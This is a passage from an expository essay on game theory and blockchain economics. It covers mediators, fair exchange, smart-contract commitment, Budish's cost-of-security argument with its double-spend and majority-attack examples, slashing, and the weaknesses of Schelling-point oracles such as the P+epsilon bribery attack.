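In other games, punishing a cheat would also hurt the punisher, so the cheat may not believe the threat. Dodis and colleagues call this an empty threat, and say the players can do without one for what they call interesting equilibria. But Hubacek, Nielsen and Rosen (2013) proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats.

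### Coalitions and saboteurs

With more players, several may cheat together. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) ask how many players, *n*, a group needs before it can do without the mediator. They assume that up to *k* players may form a coalition and will break the rules if any of them gains by it, and that up to *t* others have unknown aims and may do anything, including sabotage.

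The answer depends partly on whether the remaining players can punish a coalition, meaning they have moves that would leave every member of it worse off than under the mediator's advice. The first four rows of the table give the 2006 conditions. The last two come from *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007).

| What the players have | Punishment | Condition | Smallest group if *k* = *t* = 1 |
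|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels | Not needed | *n* > 3(*k* + *t*) | 7 |
| Private channels | Needed | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 |
| Cryptography | Not needed | *n* > 2(*k* + *t*) | 5 |
| Cryptography | Needed | *n* > *k* + 2*t* | 4 |
| Cryptography, no trusted list of public keys | Unclear | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted list of public keys | Not needed, but saves time | *n* > *k* + *t* | 3 |

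With no coalition (*k* = 0), the top row is the rule that at least four banks are needed to tolerate one liar. The top row is also the only one in which players don't have to know each other's payoffs. In the rows with cryptography, the result is approximate because a player who cheats may still gain a very small amount.

The fifth row is marked "unclear" because the 2007 paper's introduction describes a punishment as only shortening the talk, while the formal theorem lists it as a condition. The paper also proves that four players with one possible saboteur can't, in general, replace the mediator without a trusted list of keys, even with cryptography. The 4 in the fourth row therefore probably relies on such a list. These limits mean that smaller groups fail in at least one game, not necessarily in every game.

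The hardest step is the last, when the parties put the result together. Suppose three firms have jointly computed the average of their secret costs. Each holds one share of the answer, and all three shares are needed to read it. Each firm wants to know the average and prefers that its rivals not know it. A firm that receives the other two shares and withholds its own learns the average while its rivals don't.

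The 2006 solution is to exchange shares over many rounds, most of which can be dummies. In each round the shares add up to the real answer only with probability *α*, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a round is real. If a firm ever fails to send its share, the others stop for good. Suppose a firm gets 3 if everyone learns the average, 5 if it alone does, and 0 if nobody does. Withholding its share gets it 5*α* on average, compared with 3 if everyone keeps sending, so it does at least as well by sending its share as long as *α* is at most 3/5.

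This works only if nobody knows which round will be the last. For three players, the 2007 paper proves that no method with a fixed maximum number of rounds works in general, because at some point the threat to stop is no longer effective.

The methods also need private channels that nobody can intercept or, in small groups, the list of keys. Abraham and colleagues admit that using the list moves trust from the mediator to whoever keeps it, though they think people may find that easier to accept. A more serious problem for strangers on the internet is that every condition in the table depends on the number of players, so a Sybil attack defeats it. These methods therefore suit the five rival banks much better than they suit Bitcoin.

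### Partners who expect to meet again

Talking can't make the camera's buyer pay, but the prospect of buying more cameras later might. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two traders each earn 3 a round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other 0. In a single round, each trader earns more by cheating, whatever the other does.

Now suppose they trade indefinitely, and each stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of one euro in the next round. Staying honest is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *δ*). Cheating now yields 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which means *δ* ≥ 1/2. The threat to cheat permanently is credible because, once each expects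 the other to cheat, neither gains by being honest.

The traders need a higher *δ* when cheating is more tempting. With the camera's payoffs repeated every round, the buyer needs a *δ* of at least 100/130, about 0.77, and the seller needs 0.7. They also need a higher *δ* if punishment is temporary. If the traders in the first example go back to honest dealing after two rounds of punishment, they need a *δ* of about 0.62, and a single round is enough only if they don't discount the future at all. But permanent punishment can end a good partnership over one lost parcel.

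The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next round. Someone who values next month's money at 95 per cent of this month's, and thinks there is an even chance that the partner will still be trading, has a *δ* of only 0.475, so cooperation fails even in the first example. In a one-off sale *δ* is zero. Anonymity has nearly the same effect, because a cheat who can return under a new name is never punished. A known final date also has this effect, because both parties will cheat on the last day, so neither loses anything by cheating the day before, and so on back to the start.

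Strangers can get the effect of repeated play if a cheat's future partners hear about the cheating. Somebody then has to collect complaints and weed out the false ones, which is a large part of what an online marketplace does. Repeated play without a third party works best between parties that already know each other, such as a supermarket and its regular suppliers.

### Why two strangers can't swap files fairly

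For one-off deals in digital goods, there is a proof that the two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange on their own. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, gives three requirements: if both parties are honest, each ends up with what the other promised; an honest party always finds out eventually whether the exchange succeeded; and if either cheats, the honest one loses nothing of value. Sending the files directly does not meet these requirements, because a recipient can keep a copy of anything they promise to return.

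Pagnia and Gärtner showed in a 1999 report that two parties can't meet these requirements without a third. In a simple version of the argument, neither Maria nor Tom has the other's file at the start, and both do at the end. Some message must therefore be the first to give one of them, say Tom, everything needed to open Maria's file. Maria learns nothing by sending it, so she still can't open his, and Tom can stop there. Splitting the files into small pieces reduces what he gains by stopping but doesn't remove it.

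Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that, even if messages always arrive on time, fair exchange is impossible unless there is an identified process (a running program) that every participant trusts in advance.

This is consistent with the three firms finishing fairly with no third party, because their protocol gives a weaker guarantee. A firm that keeps quiet in the right round is still the only one to learn the average. The dummy rounds only make keeping quiet a bad bet, which is enough to stop a firm that wants profit but not a saboteur. The firms also agreed on what a correct answer was, whereas Tom might send Maria a file of nonsense.

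### A third party on call

The third party need not take part in every exchange. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol for swapping digital signatures, which they call optimistic, in which a third party acts only if somebody cheats or a computer crashes.

Suppose Maria and Tom want to sign a contract online. Maria first sends Tom her signature, encrypted so that only the third party can open it, with a proof that the encrypted message contains a valid signature. Tom replies with his signature, and Maria then sends hers in readable form. If she doesn't, Tom takes the encrypted version to the third party, which opens it for him and keeps his signature for Maria to collect. If Tom never replies, Maria asks the third party to cancel, and it then refuses any later request from Tom. Either of them can end the exchange fairly without the other's help.

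When both are honest, the third party earns no fee and sees no data. It works like Schwartzbach's arbiter. (Optimistic oracles, which accept an answer unless someone challenges it, use the same principle.)

Pagnia and colleagues explain that the goods must be of a kind that the third party can either produce if missing, as with Maria's signature, or cancel after delivery, as with a credit card payment. The third party also can't judge a claim that a batch of share prices arrived too late to be useful, because only the recipient knows when they arrived.

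Maria and Tom must still trust the third party not to favour one of them, for instance by cancelling for Maria but still opening her signature for Tom. Several arbiters could share the job, but then Maria might ask some of them to cancel while Tom asks the others to complete. They would have to agree on which request came first, and separate machines need a consensus protocol to do that reliably. This is one place where a ledger is useful. Roscoe, Chen and Lei, in *Fair Exchange in the Blockchain*, describe a blockchain as "a sort of trusted third party built out of many untrusted parties".

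*FairSwap* lets a buyer and a seller exchange digital goods directly, with a smart contract that settles any dispute. Running programs on a ledger is expensive, so the contract does little of the work, even when the files are large.

### A promise that nobody can take back

A ledger can also make advice binding, which a mediator can't. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo analyze Chicken with the same payoffs. Even with the best choice of odds, a mediator can get each driver only 5.25, because neither has to obey. In their scheme, each driver first deposits 10 coins in a smart contract, which then publicly recommends that both give way. A driver who dares anyway earns 7 but loses the 10 coins when the other reports it, so both give way and earn 6. The advice doesn't need to be secret, because the deposits make disobeying it unprofitable.

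Economists are interested in this kind of commitment because of the hold-up problem. Suppose a supplier must spend 40 euros on a mould that can only be used to make a part for one customer. The part costs another 20 to make and is worth 100 to the customer, and they agree on a price of 70. Once the supplier has bought the mould, the customer offers 30 instead. The supplier accepts, because 30 still covers the 20 it costs to make the part, but loses 30 euros overall. A supplier who expects this won't buy the mould, so the two miss a deal that would have gained them 40 euros in total.

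A written contract gives only partial protection, because the two can always agree to replace it, and a court will normally enforce the new terms. Richard Holden and Anup Malani have argued that blockchains could solve the problem by making renegotiation impossible, and Joshua Gans has examined similar contracts. Suppose the customer pays the 70 euros into a program that neither of them can change, even by agreement. The program pays the money to the supplier on delivery and destroys it otherwise. Then neither side gains by holding out, whether the customer refuses the part or the supplier withholds it.

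The commitment can still be undone. A majority of a ledger's users can agree to rewrite it, as Ethereum's users did after the theft from TheDAO. The customer and supplier might also sign a side agreement to return some of the money, if they can find a court to enforce it.

More importantly, the program needs a way to determine whether the goods arrived. If it relies on the buyer's and seller's reports, the power to commit can help whichever of them is cheating. *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (Goharshady, 2021) shows this with an escrow contract that people have used to trade physical goods. For the 100-euro camera, the buyer would deposit 200 euros and the seller 100. If both report that the camera arrived, the seller gets 200 and the buyer 100. If both report that it didn't, each gets their deposit back. If they disagree, the contract destroys all 300.

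Its designers expected both parties to tell the truth for fear of losing everything. But reports on a ledger are public, so whoever reports second can see the first report. A dishonest seller can keep the camera and immediately report that it arrived. The buyer then loses 200 euros by contradicting the report or 100 by confirming it, so a buyer who cares only about money confirms it. A dishonest buyer can do the same by receiving the camera and being first to report that it never came.

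Sealing both sides' answers doesn't help, because the seller wants the buyer to see its answer and can post the code that unseals it. Goharshady concludes that any escrow contract for physical goods must rely on a third party, rely on people willing to punish a cheat at their own expense, or leave at least one side open to extortion.

Hubáček and Yeo's scheme has the same difficulty, because each driver's report decides whether the other gets the 10 coins back. A driver neither gains nor loses money by reporting truthfully, so a driver could demand money for a good report. The extortionist can make the threat credible by locking up money in another smart contract and forfeiting it if they back down. Hubáček and Yeo prove that their scheme is safe from this if the recommended outcome pays both players the same, but the proof assumes that neither player has money beyond the deposit and the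 winnings, and that a court can identify the extortionist and order repayment.

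## What security by incentives costs compared with security by law

Talk, repeated dealing and an available arbiter work for people who know one another or can agree on somebody to judge. Strangers who have none of these still need an open ledger, and they have to keep paying people to keep it secure. Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, has tried to calculate how much, in a paper he first circulated in 2018 and published in final form in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

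### Three equations

The argument covers any open ledger that weights votes by something scarce, such as computing power or stake. Let *N* be the total amount of this resource that honest participants supply. Let *c* be the cost of supplying one unit of it for one unit of time, defined as the average time between blocks (ten minutes in Bitcoin). Let *p* be the reward for adding a block, including new coins and users' fees.

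Anyone may join. If miners as a group earn more than they spend, more people plug in machines, and if they earn less, some miners switch theirs off. This stops when total spending equals the reward:

*Nc* = *p*  (1)

In recent years Bitcoin's miners have received about 250,000 dollars a block, or 36 million dollars a day. By equation (1), they also spend about that much.

Now suppose an outsider wants to rewrite the ledger and brings in *A* times as much computing power as all the honest miners together, with *A* greater than 1. The attack takes *t* units of time on average, so it costs *A* × *t* × *Nc*. If a successful attack is worth *V*, it doesn't pay as long as

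*A* × *t* × *Nc* > *V*  (2)

and this has to hold for whichever *A* makes the attack cheapest. Because *Nc* appears in both equations, *p* can replace it in the second:

*p* > *V* / (*A* × *t*)  (3)

The left side of equation (3) is what users pay for every block, even when nobody attacks, and the right side is what a thief could gain once, divided by a fairly small number. A lock adds much more to a house's security than it costs, and breaking a modern code takes vastly more computation than using one. Defenders have no such advantage here. If an attack becomes a thousand times more attractive, they have to spend a thousand times more. Buterin made the same complaint informally in 2016, writing that attackers and defenders of a proof-of-work ledger spend at a ratio of one to one.

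### A two-hour attack

Budish puts numbers into equation (3) by working through a double spend. The attacker sends bitcoins to an exchange to sell for dollars, while secretly building another chain in which the same coins go to an account the attacker controls. Once the exchange has paid out, the attacker publishes the secret chain. If it is longer than the public chain, it becomes the official history, and the attacker has both the dollars and the coins.

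In the base case, the attacker spreads the payments over six blocks and the exchange waits another six before it pays, so the honest chain has to grow by twelve blocks. The secret chain may still be *i* blocks behind at that point. It gains *A* − 1 blocks on the honest chain per unit of time and has to finish one block ahead, which takes another (*i* + 1)/(*A* − 1) on average. An attacker with 51 per cent of the computing power gains so slowly that the attack takes about nine and a half hours and costs the equivalent of 59 block rewards. With 83 per cent, it takes two hours but costs 60. The cost is lowest at 59 per cent, where *A* is 1.43 and *t* is 13.99, so *A* × *t* is 20 block rewards.

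The reward for each block must therefore be at least a twentieth of what an attack could gain.

| Gain from a successful attack | Pay per block | Pay per day | Pay per year | Pay per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | $7.2 billion | $2.6 trillion | $25,000 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $72 billion | $26.3 trillion | $250,000 |

Each figure in the second row is ten times the one above it. At 40 billion dollars, the yearly cost would equal world economic output in 2023. The last column assumes 2,000 transactions per block, which share the cost of the same defence whatever their value.

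With a reward of 250,000 dollars, an attacker would have to supply about 357,000 dollars' worth of computing power every ten minutes for fourteen blocks, or roughly 5 million dollars in total. The reward therefore deters only attacks worth less than that.

Even that may overstate the cost, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards on the new chain. Twenty blocks at 250,000 dollars each would refund the 5 million. Budish proves that the net cost is zero if the attacker's running costs match those of honest miners, the puzzles don't get harder during the attack, and the coin keeps its price. He calls the assumption of no frictions unrealistic and uses the result as a benchmark.

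Sellers can protect themselves by waiting longer. If the payments and the wait together take a week instead of two hours, the necessary reward per block falls from 5 per cent of *V* to 0.09 per cent. But security against a 10-billion-dollar attack would still cost 478 billion dollars a year, and few people want to wait a week for a payment to clear.

### Guards, police and courts

Robbing a bank is unprofitable if the cost of overcoming the guards, plus the cost of overcoming the police, plus the chance of capture times the punishment, exceeds the money in the vault. Budish compares this with Bitcoin, which has only the equivalent of the guards. There must be enough of them to defeat any robber without help, and they must be on duty all the time.

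Police and courts are cheaper than security by incentives because many people can share them. One police station protects every bank in town as long as robbers don't attack them all on the same day. Even more people can share a court, because the threat of a fine can make a seller send the goods without a court case. If a town's court costs 2 million euros a year, that is 20 euros a sale when people there make 100,000 sales a year, and 2 euros a sale when they make a million.

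Budish expresses both costs per dollar of transactions. Security by law costs *F*/*H* + *g*, where *H* is the yearly volume of honest transactions, *F* is the fixed cost of police and courts, and *g* is the cost of guards per dollar. The first term shrinks as trade grows. An open ledger costs about *V*/*H*, which would also shrink if *V* stayed the same, but *V* grows because a ledger that carries more money gives a thief more to steal.

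For the United States, he adds the $300 billion a year that governments spend on police, courts and prisons to the roughly $800 billion in value added by the financial industry, and rounds the total to $1 trillion. The country's financial transactions come to at least $1 quadrillion a year, so trust costs at most about 0.1 per cent of the volume. If an attacker could reverse an hour's worth of average payments on a ledger, and sellers waited an hour before delivering, the ledger's security would cost 30 per cent of the volume.

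The American figure includes much spending unrelated to theft, so it is a cautious upper limit. However, very large trades between institutions make up most of the quadrillion dollars, and a shop that accepts credit cards pays far more than 0.1 per cent. If sellers on the ledger waited a day instead of an hour, its security would cost about 3.3 per cent, which is close to a card fee. The ledger therefore compares worst with wholesale finance, the business that banks most often proposed moving onto a ledger.

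### What an attacker stands to lose

By these sums, somebody should have robbed Bitcoin long ago. Budish's explanation is that an attacker may lose much more than the running costs.

Miners spend about 100,000 dollars on equipment per ten-minute block, which is about 40 per cent of their costs. Most of the rest goes on electricity. Budish puts the cost of tying up money in machines, including wear, at about 0.0008 per cent of their value every ten minutes, or 50 per cent a year, because the machines lose value fast. If 100,000 dollars is 0.0008 per cent of the machines' value, they are worth about 12.5 billion dollars altogether, which is close to their retail price.

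An attacker who had to buy that many machines, and whose attack made them worthless, would lose 12.5 billion dollars instead of 5 million, or 2,500 times as much. The cost of security against a 100-billion-dollar attack would fall from about 263 trillion dollars a year to a little over 100 billion, which is less than Americans pay for police, courts and prisons.

This works only if the equipment has no other use. Bitcoin miners use chips that can only compute one hash function, and deposits on a proof-of-stake ledger are in its own coin. Something must also destroy the value of the attacker's equipment or stake. The currency could collapse, a court could punish the attacker, or the protocol could confiscate the stake.

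A collapse in the coin's price would hurt miners more than other holders. Suppose a block pays 100 dollars, of which 60 goes on electricity and 40 on machines. If the coin permanently loses a fifth of its value, the block pays 80 dollars, which leaves 20 for the machines, so they are worth half as much. If the coin loses two-fifths, the machines are worth nothing.

But honest miners would lose their machines too, and everyone who held the coin would lose money. Anyone who had bet on a fall would profit, and in April 2024 traders held about 24 billion dollars of Bitcoin futures, which are contracts for betting on its price. Soubhik Deb and colleagues have argued that the threat of a collapse also does little to stop bribery. A miner with a thousandth of the computing power can't prevent a collapse by refusing a bribe, so the miner may as well take the money. A fine that falls only on those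 who accept bribes would give each miner a reason to refuse.

### The majority attacks so far

Budish lists eight majority attacks between 2018 and 2021. All of them hit smaller offshoots of Bitcoin and Ethereum.

| Coin | Date | Longest stretch of history replaced | Reported theft | Market value the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | 16 May 2018 | 22 blocks, nearly 4 hours | $18.6 million | $1.0 billion |
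| Ethereum Classic | 5 January 2019 | 140 blocks, half an hour | $1.1 million | $560 million |
| Bitcoin Gold | 23 January 2020 | 16 blocks, under 3 hours | $72,000 | $190 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | 3,700 blocks, over 13 hours | $5.6 million | $860 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | 4,200 blocks, 15 hours | $1.7 million | $840 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | 7,000 blocks, about a day | Unknown | $760 million |
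| Bitcoin SV | 24 June 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | $2.4 billion |
| Bitcoin SV | 3 August 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | $2.7 billion |

These attacks fit the model well because the attacker's machines had another use in each case. The graphics cards that mined Ethereum Classic could also mine Ethereum, and Bitcoin SV used the same chips as Bitcoin, so an attacker could rent equipment for a few hours. The analytics firm Bitquery estimated the rent for the attack of 1 August 2020 at about 192,000 dollars, compared with a theft of 5.6 million.

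A currency can keep most of its value after a double spend. Ethereum Classic lost about an eighth of its market value between the day before the first double-spend attack of August 2020 and the day before the third, and it was worth 15.6 billion dollars the following spring.

A more recent case involved Monero, a currency whose developers designed its mining for ordinary computers, as Nakamoto had wanted for Bitcoin. In August 2025 a rival project called Qubic, which paid miners to work for it, claimed to have a majority of Monero's computing power. On 14 September an 18-block rewrite of the chain, which observers attributed to Qubic, removed more than a hundred transactions. Researchers who studied the blocks doubted that Qubic ever held a lasting majority, but a large minority can also gain by withholding blocks and releasing them at a good moment. No theft came to light, and Qubic seems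 to have wanted publicity as much as money, a motive that equation (2) captures poorly.

The largest theft by majority attack in the table is $18.6 million, whereas attackers took $1.4 billion from Bybit by deceiving people and compromising software. So a ledger's users probably have more to fear from stolen keys and faulty programs than from a majority attack, at least while the sums that a majority could steal stay small.

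### Which ledgers can punish only the guilty

Confiscating an attacker's stake would impose a large loss on the attacker without a collapse in the currency's value. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) shows that a protocol's ability to do this without harming others depends on whether honest participants stay online and how late their messages can arrive.

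A ledger like Bitcoin's has to keep working when participants leave without notice, so no protocol of this type can single out an attacker who has half of the resources or more, even if messages always arrive promptly. Suppose two groups have equal computing power and neither hears from the other. Each has to assume that the other has left and carry on alone. One group is malicious and keeps its blocks to itself, then publishes them later. A newcomer sees two conflicting histories and can't tell which group was hiding, so any rule that punished the malicious group would punish the honest one if their roles were reversed. This limit applies to proof of work and to proof-of-stake ledgers that simply follow the longest chain.

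Even if honest stakeholders are required to stay online, attackers can escape punishment when messages are delayed. Suppose three groups each hold a third of the stake. Anna's group and Ben's group are honest, but messages between them are held up for weeks. The third group is malicious and tells each honest group that it has heard nothing from the other. Anna's group and the malicious group together hold two-thirds of the stake, so they confirm one set of payments, while Ben's group and the malicious group confirm a conflicting set. By the time Anna and Ben discover the conflict, the malicious group has sold its stake. If nobody knows in advance how late a message can be, no protocol can make an attacker with a third of the stake pay for the attack, even by punishing everybody.

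Budish and colleagues prove that targeted punishment is possible if honest stakeholders stay online and there is a known limit on delays. The limit may be days or weeks, which gives people time to telephone each other if the network fails. Their protocol works against any attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake. Suppose the total stake is €9 billion and the attacker holds €5.5 billion. If two conflicting blocks are confirmed, the holders of at least €3 billion of stake must have signed both. Once the ledger excludes that stake, the attacker has at most €2.5 billion left and honest stakeholders have €3.5 billion, so they can agree on a corrected ledger. Deposits have to stay locked for longer than the longest delay.

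An attacker with two-thirds or more of the stake controls the protocol's equivalent of a court, and Ertem Nusret Tas and colleagues have proved that it can always withdraw the stake it should forfeit before the ledger records the fine.

The positive theorem applies to a protocol with three rounds of voting, which its inventors designed for the purpose. They found that in the two-round version of Tendermint, a well-known protocol, the evidence can arrive too late. Ethereum's design resembles theirs in many ways, including slashing and long withdrawal delays, but the theorem doesn't prove that Ethereum can punish every attacker of that size.

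Slashing also does little against validators that stop signing. An attacker with more than a third of Ethereum's stake can stop blocks from becoming final this way. The protocol cannot prove that a validator stopped on purpose, since it may have lost its connection, so it fines the validator slowly. Budish calculates that halting Ethereum for a day would cost the attacker 0.09 per cent of the total honest stake, and halting it for a week would cost 4.68 per cent. If the honest stake were worth 10 billion euros, that would be 9 million euros for the day and 468 million for the week.

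### Replies

In a 2019 paper that extends the first version of Budish's paper, the economists Joshua Gans and Neil Gandal examined whether the argument also applies to other kinds of ledger. They found that proof of stake costs as much as proof of work for the same security, but the cost is money tied up in deposits instead of electricity. This follows from the equations, which hold whatever *c* consists of, but it leaves out slashing. They also found that limiting the number of writers, as a permissioned ledger does, saves no more than an open ledger could save by adjusting its block rewards. That result holds only if the writers face no penalties outside the ledger. A consortium of five banks can sue a member that cheats, so it doesn't need to pay for security in every block.

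Huberman, Leshno and Moallemi, who modelled Bitcoin as a monopoly without a monopolist, offer another reply, that the costs of security have to be weighed against those of a powerful middleman. Budish agrees that high fees in finance matter, but notes that Visa's revenue is about 0.25 per cent of the payments it carries. A middleman's price also doesn't have to rise with the amount a thief could steal.

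Putting more transactions into each block is more promising, because the reward per block in equation (3) doesn't depend on how many transactions share it. If Bitcoin carried a thousand times as many, security against a billion-dollar attack would cost 25 dollars a transaction instead of 25,000. But the extra traffic would probably give a thief more to steal, which would cancel part of the saving. Some designs settle small payments elsewhere and use the ledger only for occasional large ones, but so far the systems that handle the small payments have relied on other kinds of trust.

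Many of Bitcoin's supporters told Budish that its community would respond to an attack by agreeing to restore the old history and changing the hash function, which would make the attacker's machines useless. That might well work once, but it would also make the honest miners' machines useless, and mining would at first run on general-purpose computers that an attacker could rent. A few influential people would also decide whose payments stand, as they did in the chat room in 2013, and a bank that had lost a billion dollars might not want to depend on them.

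Daniel Moroz and colleagues suggest that the victim could fight back by renting a majority of the computing power and making the original chain the longest again. In their model the threat of retaliation can deter the attack, but every large user would have to be able to get a majority quickly. Jacob Leshno, Rafael Pass and Elaine Shi propose a version of Bitcoin that stops permanently when it detects conflicting payments. This prevents the theft, but somebody then has to restart the ledger.

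The strongest objection to the comparison with law is that many people can't use the law. Courts may be slow, corrupt or too expensive for the sum in dispute, and the government itself may steal from them. Budish's average for the United States doesn't apply to somebody in Venezuela. Law also fails against people it can't reach, such as the North Korean hackers behind the Bybit theft, although the ledger's incentives didn't prevent that theft either.

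Budish accepts that some people, such as those trading on black markets, will pay a high price to avoid the law. If an attacker could steal at most 10 million dollars, each transaction would have to bring in about 250 dollars for security. That is cheap for a smuggler who would otherwise move suitcases of cash, but not for a family sending 50 dollars abroad. The price falls to about 10 cents if attackers would lose their machines, so an open ledger is affordable for people without courts mainly when an attack would ruin the currency they save in. The case is different for someone in Argentina who holds a dollar token, because American law protects the dollars even if Argentine law doesn't.

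Most real ledgers will probably combine incentives and law. Courts would deal with the rare attacker who collects two-thirds of the stake, and slashing would deal with smaller ones. Budish asks what open consensus adds if it still needs the law. One answer is that it reduces the law's role. A company that runs the ledger can refuse customers or raise the fees on ordinary payments, but a court that acts only after a huge fraud can't. The combination still falls short of Nakamoto's aim, and it is worth the money only to people whom the company would otherwise exclude or overcharge.

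### When the signatures themselves are in doubt

The three equations assume that the cryptography is secure. On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and did not name an algorithm. According to *NYT узнала новые детали об уязвимости в шифровании, на котором держится биткойн* (Герцен, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine *Profil*, the *New York Times* reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, which Bitcoin uses for its signatures, and that exploiting it wouldn't take a quantum computer. Nobody has published an attack, but *Design for a Bitcoin cryptography upgrade* (2026), which several Bitcoin developers released on 7 December, describes confidence in Bitcoin's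 curve as eroding.

The price of a bitcoin fell by a third on 5 December, to about 40,900 dollars, and had recovered to about 47,500 by the 8th. By Budish's figures, a permanent fall of that size would destroy more than four-fifths of the value of the mining machines, and with it most of the deterrent to a majority attack, even if no miner had cheated.

Anthropic and OpenAI can order their staff to replace systems vulnerable to quantum computers, and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A bank can do the same and issue its customers new keys. Nobody can give that order for Bitcoin. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (2026), developers who signed as individuals promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027 and said that adoption would depend on Bitcoin's users. Even if the users agree, owners will have to move their own coins to the new kind of signature,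 which those who have died or lost their keys cannot do. The users would then have to choose between leaving those coins open to theft and freezing them. A disagreement over a similar choice split Ethereum in two in 2016.

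## Whether incentives can make people report outside facts truthfully

Budish calculated the cost of keeping a ledger's records intact, but an intact record can still be false. Locher and colleagues' theorem about outside facts left open whether a crowd of strangers could supply those facts if they were paid so that telling the truth was each one's best choice. People have proposed such schemes since 2014, and each fix has exposed another weakness.

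### Why agreement about records doesn't carry over to facts

Suppose a smart contract insures a cargo and pays out if a ship hasn't reached Rotterdam by 1 June. The computers that maintain the blockchain can recompute the cargo owner's balance from past transfers, but they can't compute where the ship is. Buterin (2014) made the same point in *SchellingCoin*, where he wrote that cryptography can't show whether the temperature in Berlin is 11, 17 or 2,725 degrees. Thermometers don't solve the problem, because somebody has to judge which ones to trust.

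Some outside data come with proof, such as records from another blockchain and the results of long computations (Adler, Berryhill and colleagues, *ASTRAEA*, 2018). Some services can also prove which page a website sent to a visitor. But the site's owner can alter the page or show different visitors different things, so proof of what the port's website published doesn't establish where the ship was.

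Asking more people doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) shows this by comparing two situations. In one, the ship is late, 80 per cent of reporters honestly say so, and the other 20 per cent have taken bribes to say it arrived. In the other, the ship arrived on time and 20 per cent honestly say so, but 80 per cent have taken bribes to say it is late. The ledger contains the same reports in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must pay the same people. A program therefore can't single out the liars and fine them, the way Ethereum fines validators who sign conflicting messages.

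### Paying people to agree

Buterin's 2014 proposal relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one example, two prisoners in separate cells get the same list of eight numbers and go free if they pick the same one. Seven of the numbers look arbitrary and the other is 100,000. Most people pick 100,000 because they expect the other prisoner to notice it too. An answer that people converge on in this way, without communicating, is called a Schelling point.

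Buterin thought that the truth was the most powerful Schelling point. To find the price of a coin, his program would have each user submit a hash of their answer and reveal the answer one block later, so that nobody can copy someone else's answer. It would then sort the answers and pay the users whose answers fall in the middle half. He compared this to detectives questioning suspects in separate rooms, where the suspects can all tell the same true story but would struggle to invent the same lie.

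In the simpler yes-or-no version, everyone who votes with the majority gets 1 coin and everyone else gets nothing. Suppose the ship is in fact late.

| Your payoff | You vote "late" | You vote "arrived" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "late" | 1 | 0 |
| Most others vote "arrived" | 0 | 1 |

If everyone expects the others to vote "late", nobody gains by voting differently, so honest voting is a Nash equilibrium. Voting "arrived" is also an equilibrium if everyone expects the others to do so, and it pays just as well. The payoffs in the table would be the same if the ship were in port, so the truth affects the result only by shaping what voters expect of one another. Similarly, Bitcoin's miners can settle on any branch that they all expect the others to choose.

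Buterin saw several ways to disturb those expectations. Somebody with 49 per cent of the votes could announce a false answer in advance, and others might follow for fear of being left out. In theory, somebody with 1 per cent could do the same by offering a tiny payment for agreeing, though he thought this absurd in practice because nobody could coordinate the switch. Reporters with a financial stake in a price could also move the result in their favour by changing their answers slightly, while staying within the middle half of answers.

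### A bribe that costs nothing

In January 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Miller found a more serious problem, which *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) explains. Suppose *P*, the reward for voting with the majority, is 1 coin, and epsilon, a small premium, is 0.1 coins. Someone who wants the contract to treat the late ship as arrived makes a binding promise, for instance through a smart contract: "If you vote 'arrived' and the majority votes 'late', I will pay you 1.1 coins. If the majority votes 'arrived', I will pay you nothing."

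| Your payoff with the bribe | You vote "late" | You vote "arrived" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "late" | 1 | 1.1 |
| Most others vote "arrived" | 0 | 1 |

Voting "arrived" now pays more in both rows, so it is a dominant strategy. Even a voter who is certain that the attack will fail does better by joining it. Everyone who cares only about money therefore votes "arrived", and the false answer wins. The scheme then pays each of them 1 coin, and the briber owes nothing because the promise applied only if the truth won.

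With 101 voters, the briber could owe money to at most 50 of them, since 51 false votes would be a majority. The promise could therefore cost at most 50 × 1.1 = 55 coins. The briber locks up 55 coins to make the promise believable and takes them all back afterwards.

A commenter on the LessWrong post DanielVarga (2015), *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, objected that the false vote isn't strictly dominant. If the other votes split evenly, one voter decides the result and may care about it. Suppose a voter would lose 10 coins if the oracle gave a false answer, and otherwise expects the truth to win. The extra 0.1 coins for voting falsely is then worth taking only if the voter puts the chance of casting the deciding vote below about one in a hundred. Buterin replied that an even split is unrealistic among many players, and that he prefers to assume the chance is zero.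 He is probably right about a crowd of thousands, but a small panel whose members have a lot to lose could resist the attack.

One of three repairs Buterin considered would let the next round of voters decide who deserved a reward in this round, to force a briber to corrupt all later rounds as well. But openly bribing the voters in one future round gives the voters before them a reason to cooperate with the briber, so corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one.

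Voters can also agree to split their votes. If 51 vote "late" and 50 vote "arrived", the true answer, "late", wins and the group collects 51 + 55 = 106 coins instead of 101. But if the bribe is big enough, every voter assigned to vote "late" would rather switch, and the agreement fails.

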